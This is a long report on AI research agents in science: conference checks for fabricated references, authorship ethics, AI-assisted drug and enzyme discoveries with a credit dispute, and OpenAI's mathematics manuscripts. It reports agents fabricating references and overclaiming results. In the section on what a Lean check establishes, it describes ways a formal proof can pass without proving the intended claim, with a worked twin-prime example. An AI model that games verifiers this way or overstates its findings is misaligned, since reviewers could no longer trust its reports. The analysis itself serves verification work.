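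ICLR checked papers for references to works that do not exist. A program compared each paper's references with bibliographic databases and the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined every paper with a flagged reference. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without further review and let their authors appeal. It rejected 779 papers this way for procedural and content violations of all kinds, about 4% of valid submissions. Fabricated references partly explain why the rate was higher than in past years, but ICLR does not say how many of the 779 rejections they caused.

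This check detects careless use of AI more readily than bad science. The LSTM error in The AI Scientist's paper would probably have passed, since a mistaken attribution can still cite a real publication. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the conclusions of the agents' papers went beyond their experiments. A reviewer can notice this, but NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments and does not expect them to verify every line. Both of the agents' papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference could have rejected them without considering the science.

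### Why an AI system cannot be an author

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says that AI systems cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Most publishers and journals now have such a rule, according to Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. Resnik and colleagues defend the rule by distinguishing between causing an event and being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, the child has caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible. In their view, current AI systems cause results as the child does, but cannot accept blame or consent to publication because they lack an understanding of moral duties and any internal motivation to fulfil them.

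Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires and that future systems might have it. But much of their case would hold even if views about machine understanding changed, because journals would still need an author who is accountable for the paper after publication.

They place three duties on the people who use these systems:

- Oversight: stay involved throughout the research and treat the system as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes.
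- Disclosure: state which system and version contributed, and what it did, prominently enough for readers to notice.
- Accountability: respond to questions after publication, share data and code, correct errors and answer any allegation of misconduct.

Disclosure is the easiest duty to turn into a rule. *AI and authorship*, a statement of publishing norms, asks authors to give the tool's name, version and provider, when they used it and for which tasks. Resnik and colleagues would also like each research agent to have a permanent identification number, so that others could trace a recurring error across all the papers it affected. They admit that frequent updates make it hard to say when a system has become a different one.

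Resnik and colleagues would hold a user morally responsible if an agent invents data, although they accept that a senior scientist does not usually take full blame for a student's misconduct. United States regulations allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intent, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI output without reviewing it. No established procedure yet distinguishes this kind of recklessness from ordinary negligence.

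### Can people vouch for what they could not check?

An agent may use a statistical method that its user has never learned, or make thousands of small decisions that nobody reads. The user could sign the resulting paper but could not honestly claim to know that it is right. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI systems cannot take responsibility for a paper but denies that scientific authorship requires responsibility. He argues that journals that insist on it in order to exclude AI would have to change their treatment of human authors substantially. He suggests that journals could instead drop responsibility as a criterion or make each author responsible only for a particular intellectual contribution.

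Resnik and colleagues concede that users may not know every decision an agent made, but argue that a person still operates the system and should therefore take responsibility for the accuracy of its work. They say that people who have contributed too little to qualify as authors should contribute more, preferably from the start and at the important decision points. If it is too late for that, they suggest that someone could audit the data or reproduce an experiment.

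This reply settles who must answer when a paper is wrong, but it does not give that person the knowledge to answer well. Human collaborations partly solve this problem. A biologist can sign a paper containing statistics beyond her ability because a statistician has also signed it and can defend that part. When an agent did the statistics, there may be no such colleague. The user then needs to find a person who can check the work, or limit the paper's claims to what the authors have been able to test. Reading the output is not enough, because automation bias can lead even an expert to approve a machine's mistakes.

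The duty of oversight therefore limits how many papers a person can responsibly sign, no matter how many an agent can write. If Autoscience wanted to publish the internal papers its staff had no time to read, no one at the company could yet sign them under Resnik and colleagues' standard.

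## Robin, Co-Scientist and Claude: findings in biology

Resnik and colleagues want people to stay involved throughout research that uses AI agents. Biologists mostly still have to be involved, because someone must grow the cells and run the tests. In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on Robin, from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, and Co-Scientist, from Google. Both systems propose experiments for people to carry out, and both had suggested drugs that did well in early laboratory tests. In September Anthropic announced that agents running on its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses. A biologist in Copenhagen said he had studied the enzymes for four years and had shared his unpublished work with Claude.

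### How Robin arrived at an eye drug

Dry age-related macular degeneration is the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries, and doctors have few treatments for it. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, describes how the Robin system searched for a drug to treat the disease.

Starting from the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and Robin adopted the top-ranked one, improving phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium. This layer of cells behind the retina swallows and digests waste from the light-sensing cells. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on phagocytosis and existing treatments, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in the same way. FutureHouse had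 used experts' comparisons to write the judging model's instructions, and on average about seven of the model's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. This overlap shows agreement with the experts but doesn't show that the drugs work.

People did the laboratory work, testing the top five candidates at doses taken from published studies. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads because these were easier to get. They uploaded the measurements with a prompt naming the analysis they wanted, and Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, wrote the code for it. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch still depends heavily on prompts written by specialists.

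One of the five drugs, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called rho kinase, increased the cells' uptake of beads. Robin recommended measuring how the drug changed gene activity, and the experiment showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene whose protein pumps fats out of cells. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another rho kinase inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

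The preprint's abstract calls Robin the first AI system to discover and validate a drug candidate autonomously, but also calls the approach "semi-autonomous", which is more accurate. People ran every experiment, changed one of the test's main ingredients and decided when a candidate was good enough to stop searching. Robin is therefore closer to level 2 on King's scale than to the closed loop of level 3.

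### One dataset, two effect sizes

The team exposed a standard line of human retinal cells to each drug for an hour and then added the beads for three hours. The beads glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed, so brighter cells have taken in more beads. Control cells received DMSO, the solvent used to dissolve the drugs.

Finch calculated that ripasudil raised uptake to 7.5 times the control level, while a human scientist who analysed the data got 1.75 times. Ghareeb and colleagues report both numbers but don't explain the gap in the main text. They describe the two analyses as similar, except that the human also removed background glow, which was minimal. Subtracting the same background from treated and control cells would raise the ratio between them, so that step can't account for the human's lower figure. Gating, the choice of which particles to count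 as healthy single cells, is a possible cause. It varies between scientists, and Finch's own results vary between runs on identical data.

In both analyses, the drug increased uptake. The claim that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 is weaker, because the team used ripasudil at five times the concentration (100 micromolar versus 20). Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need different doses and longer exposure.

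Ripasudil made cells take up more beads over three hours, but this is far from showing that it preserves patients' sight. In an update to its original announcement, FutureHouse (2025) reports further validation in primary human retinal stem cells, which are closer to living tissue than a long-established cell line. Doctors already know much about ripasudil's safety in the eye, which should shorten the time needed to reach a trial. The trial would still have to show that enough of the drug reaches the retina and that it slows the disease.

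Other researchers had already suggested rho kinase inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration, and Robin's literature search had turned up a paper showing that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in cells from human donors. Robin's makers acknowledged in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the finding was not a bold leap and needed further validation. One of them, Andrew White, said people could debate how obvious it was but it would help patients in the end, though no test in patients yet supports that prediction.

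### Faster than what?

The claim that Robin works about 200 times faster than people is plausible for reading several hundred papers and ranking 30 drugs, but not for the experiments. The cells had to cover the bottom of the dish and then grow for another seven days before anyone could test a drug on them. The main text of the preprint predicts that Robin will speed up drug discovery but reports no timed comparison with a human team.

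Suppose that reading and analysis take a human team 20 weeks and the laboratory work takes 10. Software that does the reading and analysis 200 times faster cuts the 20 weeks to less than a day. The whole project then takes

10 + 20/200 = 10.1 weeks

instead of 30, which makes it about three times faster. If five years of clinical trials follow, the time from first idea to treatment falls by about 7%. These durations are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the laboratory and the clinic take most of the time. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that each biomedical test is only partly informative, as well as slow and costly.

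### Co-Scientist on leukaemia and liver scarring

Co-Scientist is a group of agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that generate, debate and revise hypotheses, according to Google DeepMind (2026). It looked for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) reports that the system wrote proposals in the style of grant applications and that expert oncologists reviewed them and selected some for testing.

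The tests used leukaemia cells grown in the laboratory. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* reports that single drugs and combinations killed cells selectively at clinically relevant concentrations. The concentration matters because many substances can kill cancer cells in a dish at doses that no patient could survive. According to Nature Asia, the *Nature* paper states that the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

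Because oncologists chose among Co-Scientist's proposals, it is hard to say how much of the success is due to the software. A fair test would compare its drugs with ones the same oncologists picked unaided, and would include some of the proposals they rejected.

The second application was liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) puts deaths from cirrhosis at more than 1.4 million a year. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, and his colleagues asked Co-Scientist for treatments that act on epigenetic changes, chemical changes that affect a gene's activity without altering its DNA sequence. The system identified three targets and suggested existing drugs that act on them. When the researchers tested the drugs in organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells, the drugs reduced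 scarring. Organoids may be a better guide than older models, which reproduce human fibrosis poorly, but they lack the circulation and most of the immune system of a real liver.

The team told PsyPost, in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that they gave Co-Scientist a single prompt. The system produced its ideas from that prompt, but people had already chosen the disease and the kind of mechanism, and they later ran the tests. Google Research confirms that experts guided the work in all of Co-Scientist's laboratory applications. Although people are still involved in most steps of the discovery cycle, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, in a commentary quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, sees Robin and Co-Scientist as a shift towards a cycle "with AI involved in every step".

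### An answer that a team already had

Co-Scientist's best-known result was one its human collaborators had already reached. Some stretches of DNA spread between bacteria inside particles built from virus parts, and they can carry genes that matter for antibiotic resistance. Over several years, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out that one family of this DNA reaches so many species by picking up tails, the parts viruses use to attach to cells, from different viruses. Before publishing, they asked Co-Scientist how the DNA spreads so widely, and it proposed the same explanation within days.

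Using an unpublished answer was a sensible test of the system, and Kirgis and colleagues later used unpublished papers in a similar way. But the Imperial group had already published part of the explanation. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had received the group's 2023 paper, which described how these elements take tails from viruses. At that time the group thought an element could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell. Penadés replied that all the pieces had been published but were scattered, and that the system had put them together.

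His answer is reasonable, and it makes the achievement similar to Robin's, because Co-Scientist connected published findings that people had not yet connected in print. It doesn't support the comparison in PsyPost's headline with the decade the mystery took humans. The human team spent much of its time on experiments that showed which explanation was right. Co-Scientist produced a hypothesis, which its users could recognise as correct only because they had already done those experiments.

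### Claude and the Copenhagen enzymes

Anthropic formed a biology research group in spring 2026 and built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 23 September it published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which credits Claude with the discovery under "only high-level direction from our scientists".

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* gives Anthropic's account of the search. About 950 agents worked through a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR,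 the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

Early results suggest ART might be programmable, like CRISPR, but Anthropic doesn't know what it does. Its usefulness, if any, is therefore unclear, as Bassi notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026). Anthropic released the findings as a preprint without peer review. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic distributed. The company says the laboratory works only at the two lowest biosafety levels and handles no pathogens that can infect humans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that the announcement describes no outside oversight of the laboratory.

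Four days later the New York Times published the objections of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of that report, he says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched the team's work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The group used data from a 2022 experiment, which Anthropic says its AI found by itself. He had worked with Claude constantly over the past three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the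 enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used these drafts to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre has since begun winding down his projects with Claude and says he is moving to other companies' models. Anthropic last modified its announcement on 7 October and still presents the system as Claude's discovery in the title. On 16 October, Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) still treated the matter as a dispute.

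The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Anthropic denies knowing of any published description and Mestre says his was unpublished. The company also accepts that other researchers had already identified the reverse transcriptase, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic claims that the repeats and the additional protein are new findings. If Mestre's drafts describe those features, he knew of them first, even if Claude found them independently.

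Independent discovery is quite possible, because two groups that analyse the same data can notice the same pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had separately described a comparable but distinct system. But if the model had been exposed to Mestre's drafts, they might have guided its search. Nothing in the public accounts rules this out except Anthropic's assurance.

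### What a provenance record would have to contain

King wants a log of human and machine contributions for every scientific claim, which is a form of provenance record. To settle a dispute over credit, the log would also have to cover what happened before the research began.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| When did the Copenhagen group recognise the repeats and the second gene? | Dated drafts, analysis code and notes | The group |
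| What did Mestre give Claude, and on what terms? | Upload dates, files, account type and privacy settings | Mestre and Anthropic |
| Could that material have reached the model? | Exact model version, its training sources and their dates | Anthropic |
| How did the agents reach the finding? | Instructions, searches, files opened and candidates rejected | Anthropic |
| What did people contribute? | Records of who chose the leads and ran the experiments | Anthropic |

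Mestre could probably establish his own dates without Anthropic's help, but he can't show whether his drafts influenced Claude, because the company holds nearly all the relevant evidence. Anthropic is unlikely to publish its training data, and Mestre may not want to publish an unfinished manuscript, so an independent examiner would have to see both in confidence.

Nihar Shah, the computer scientist who tested The AI Scientist-v2, proposed in Undark that journals and conferences audit the logs and code behind AI-generated research. Such audits would help reviewers see how the agents worked, but not what the model had learned beforehand. An auditor might learn from a log that an agent opened a particular dataset, but not why the model selected it. An examiner could search the training data for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts, although a search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase.

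Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded the relevant drafts. If that model found the repeats, his drafts were evidently unnecessary for the discovery. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model might be less capable.

Similar disputes would be easier to resolve if researchers kept better evidence from the start. A scientist can compute a digital fingerprint of a draft, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit that code with a public service that records the date. The deposit proves that the draft existed on that date, but doesn't reveal its contents. Journals' refusal to list AI systems as authors doesn't help here, since the dispute is about which people deserve credit, and perhaps patents.

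### Typing unpublished results into a company's model

Researchers who give a commercial model an unpublished result trust the company not to train on it, let its staff read it or lose it to an intruder. A company that only sells software has little reason to care about a new viral enzyme, but one with its own biology laboratory may be a competitor. Mestre's move to other providers only partly solves this, because Google and other developers also do scientific research.

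Some customers can get stronger protection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The system is due to be released in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero data retention on two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers in sectors such as finance, healthcare and law. A doctoral student with an individual subscription may not have comparable terms.

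Deleting everything also has drawbacks. Anthropic argues that some misuse, such as the use of stolen credentials, is hard to detect without monitoring. Deletion would also destroy evidence that a researcher might need in a dispute like Mestre's. Storage under the customer's control is better for such disputes because the researcher's institution keeps a copy of what its staff uploaded. An institution could also keep drafts on its own computers by running a model with downloadable parameters there, though such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

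### What scientists want to check for themselves

Five aspects of trust emerged from interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists: privacy, validation, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Ai2, a nonprofit institute that builds AI research tools, published the findings in November 2026 in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*.

Many of the scientists welcomed help with large datasets, code, documentation and administration. Several said they check AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they requested and which files it opened. Even a correct result may be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent produced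 it, or if the agent read confidential data without permission.

Ai2 also concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how developers evaluate the agents. It proposes tests, such as one that would check whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence in a literature review.

Some of the interviewees' concerns would remain even if the tools made no mistakes. One early-career biologist limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach to students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from it. The interviewees came from a network Ai2 had built through an earlier survey, so the interviews show what kinds of concern exist but not how common each is.

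### Does science need autonomous tools?

Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University, one of Resnik's co-authors, goes further than the interviewees. In an opinion article for Newsday, he argues that science doesn't need autonomous research tools at all. He says people who claim the tools save money often leave out development, environmental damage, human supervision and the cost of redoing faulty work, while those who claim they speed up progress overlook the many poor results that people have to sort through. On climate change, he argues that scientists already know enough to act, so faster research would not supply what is missing.

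Hosseini also doubts that rules and technical safeguards will fix the problems, because users can bypass many safeguards and AI systems sometimes ignore instructions. He would prefer to have AI check and strengthen research done by people, an approach he calls "AI in the loop". He thinks that having people check autonomous AI's output gives them a secondary role in their own field and mainly benefits AI developers.

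In drug research, the counterargument is that many patients can't wait. Ghareeb and colleagues report that about 1.5 million people in the United States have macular degeneration that threatens their sight. They also describe how slowly researchers find new uses for old drugs. Scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts by 2010, but took another ten years to find that it could protect hearing. For ketamine, the comparable delay was 22 years. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) argues that systems like Robin could reshape early drug discovery if governments support the necessary data, infrastructure and incentives.

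Hosseini's climate example doesn't answer this argument. With dabrafenib, the missing step was connecting published facts, which Robin and Co-Scientist appear to do well. But neither system shows that research has to be autonomous to gain from this. People chose the questions and ran the tests, and a person who analyzed the ripasudil data separately found a much smaller effect than Finch did. Such checks take little time compared with the experiments. In the invented 30-week project above, two weeks of human selection and reanalysis would lengthen the accelerated version from about 10 weeks to about 12.

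## OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematical proofs don't require laboratory experiments or clinical trials, so checking a proof can easily take longer than finding it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Fewer than half of the main results came with formal proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. Experts have to read the other proofs line by line, and they still have some work to do on the formal ones.

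### What OpenAI published

OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, grouped into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a principal result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so 722 is not a count of discoveries. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of its chatbot.

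Some of the claims concern famous problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the limits of approximate computation, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Another manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that a certain function has no zeros with a real part above 1/2. OpenAI says its model has ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal". This result did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the paper for readability.

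About 42% of the main results had a formal proof some days after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and about 216 did not. OpenAI warned in the repository that some unformalised results could contain errors, and promised to fix them quickly.

The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the three withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs.

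### What a Lean check establishes

Lean checks only the formal statement it is given, so a proof can pass without establishing the intended claim. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. The proof might establish a different theorem that resembles the claim, redefine a term so that the claim becomes trivially true, or assume the result as an axiom. Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, catches these tricks by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, but a person still has to check that the trusted copy states the intended claim.

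One wrong symbol can be enough to spoil it. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The following theorem looks like a formal version of it, complete with a proof:

```
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime) :=
  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

In words, the statement is that for every whole number N there is a whole number p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. The proof uses p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, so the condition doesn't apply and the statement is true regardless of which numbers are prime. To express the real conjecture, the author should have written "and" (∧) instead of the arrow. Lean cannot flag the mistake because the faulty statement is valid mathematics.

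An expert would spot this error in a single line, but a research result may depend on pages of definitions. Sometimes the original wording is also ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent's work on Paul Erdős's problem 741, in which "density" can have several meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and a third remains open.

A Lean check also does not show whether a result is new or worth having. In August OpenAI announced results on ten problems and said each had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Formally verifying the proofs does not address this criticism, because it is not about whether they are correct.

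Formalising a proof can also take far more work than writing it for human readers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The 18-page version could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain, but the formal version had to derive it from first principles. This may be one reason so many of the October results still lack formal proofs.

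### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

A month earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had announced its best-known mathematical result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids such as air and water. It said its agents had proved that smooth three-dimensional flows can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether this can happen. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and that another model then took 17 hours to formalise it.

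The proof needs a smooth outside force to drive the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the prize problem has versions with and without such a force, and that most people mean those without by "the Navier–Stokes problem". The result therefore leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

OpenAI also faces a dispute over credit. It began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours about work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The two had worked together in their own time for about a year on a related problem about fluids without viscosity, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. OpenAI recognises their priority on that problem. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties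 between its proof and other research.

On 6 October a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which compares OpenAI's written proof with the Lean code. The team found that the code often places stronger conditions on the functions involved than the written proof does, and proving a lemma under stronger conditions does not prove it under weaker ones. Its main example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, where the code does not faithfully translate the written argument. The Lean check therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

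Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but Lean never checked the paper's 166-page argument, which mathematicians have spent weeks studying.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay institute has said that the problem is "apparently" solved and that the proof needs verification. The institute's rules require a long evaluation. Other researchers have begun to work through the mathematics. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) draws on OpenAI's manuscript, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November. Such work may produce a proof that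 people can follow, but it is not a peer review of OpenAI's manuscript.

### What mathematicians have confirmed since October

The clearest progress is on Erdős's problems. In August Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing them, chose 68 difficult open conjectures for a test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, many by OpenAI's October release. Bloom had selected or reviewed a formal statement of every conjecture before OpenAI published its proofs. If the proofs use those statements, a mistake like the one in the twin prime example is unlikely.

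The most famous claims will take longer to settle, since experts often need months or years to accept a major result. Peter Woit, of Columbia University's mathematics department, wrote in *Slopocalypse* that some of the proofs were "just wrong" and that the collection was disorganised and hard to read. A commenter on his blog looked closely at a paper on a model of magnetism and found its proofs unclear, but would not call them nonsense.

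The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine senior researchers who advise AI companies on how to release mathematical results. It has said that its involvement is not an endorsement. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* mistakenly described the breakthroughs as confirmed by OpenAI's new advisory group. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), AGMAI regards publication as the start of a process in which people come to understand the work.

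### How much reading remains

In February, OpenAI shared its attempts at a set of research problems from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions in the project's second round, with two or three referees for each.

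Suppose that 58% of the 719 remaining manuscripts lack a formal proof, the same share as for the main results. Suppose also that two experts read each one and that each expert needs 20 hours. Then the work would take

417 manuscripts × 2 experts × 20 hours = 16,680 hours,

or about nine years for one person working full time. The table shows how the total changes if the experts need 60 hours each, or if they read only one manuscript for each of the 216 main results without a formal proof.

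| What the experts read | 20 hours per review | 60 hours per review |
|---|---|---|
| One manuscript per unformalised main result (216) | 8,640 hours | 25,920 hours |
| Every unformalised manuscript (417) | 16,680 hours | 50,040 hours |

The hours per review are guesses, and a long proof in an unfamiliar style could take much more than 60 hours. The number of available experts may limit reviewing more than the hours do. First Proof's referees each handled about three reviews. At that rate, reading all 417 manuscripts twice would need 278 referees with the right specialisms. These figures also leave out the formalised results, for which someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim and search the literature for earlier work.

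### Who has offered to check, and who would pay

AGMAI advises OpenAI but has not taken on the refereeing. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an external advisory board and they set up an independent body instead. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members work without pay and that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical, legal and communications support.

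AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, distinguishes results by whether anyone understands them. A mathematician who fully understands a paper should submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. If nobody fully understands it, the AI company must take responsibility for making sure people come to understand it, and should help pay for that work. AGMAI wants established nonprofit institutions to distribute the money, so that neither the companies nor AGMAI decides which work to support.

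OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on the major results. It did not give amounts in its October announcement or offer to pay referees. These events may help experts understand the most important papers, but they are less likely to get anyone to check a minor result in an obscure field.

Other mathematicians don't accept that the work is theirs to do. The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A meeting of 32 mathematicians later in October took a more cooperative approach. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for resources for collaborative work and for universities to give more credit to different kinds of scholarship. It accepts that changing how departments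 evaluate research may temporarily increase the burden on their staff. If professors do the checking as part of their jobs, universities will pay for much of it.

OpenAI handled its next major claim differently. On 26 October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reported that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. This could keep other mathematicians from wasting time on a faulty proof, but nobody outside the committee can check it for errors until it is released.

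OpenAI remains responsible for the manuscripts. AGMAI states that it has no power over a company's decisions and that the company must answer for them. OpenAI's early record of accountability is good, though quick corrections still depend on someone finding the errors. OpenAI withdrew its faulty papers in a day, whereas the A-Lab's formal correction took more than two years. OpenAI also keeps earlier versions public.

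### Reading the proofs without running the model

Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model, but not OpenAI's account of how the model found it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, which reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims of this kind as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

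AGMAI had asked for details that would make such claims easier to assess. OpenAI rejected the group's most important recommendation, but Woit is too harsh in saying that the company completely ignored the recommendations.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, and said such testing was important |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used GitHub, and said it was exploring alternatives |
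| Give the model's name, prompts, reasoning summary, time and cost for each result | Left the model unnamed, gave an average for computing and summarised the reasoning for 10 families |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Had formalised about 42% of the main results within days, with more to follow |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Reported that the model attempted about 4,000 problems |

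Engadget says OpenAI did not release the prompts it used, but thezvi quotes a prompt line telling the model to resolve a problem even if it was open.

The average of three hours per result may also cover only the successes. If it does, and failed attempts took just as long, 4,000 attempts would have used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families.

### A test with a fixed budget

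Epoch AI measured the cost of failure directly in a test whose results it published on 1 September. It gave five models one attempt at each of Bloom's 68 conjectures. An attempt ended when the model produced a formal proof or disproof that Comparator accepted, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours. The models had no human guidance or internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

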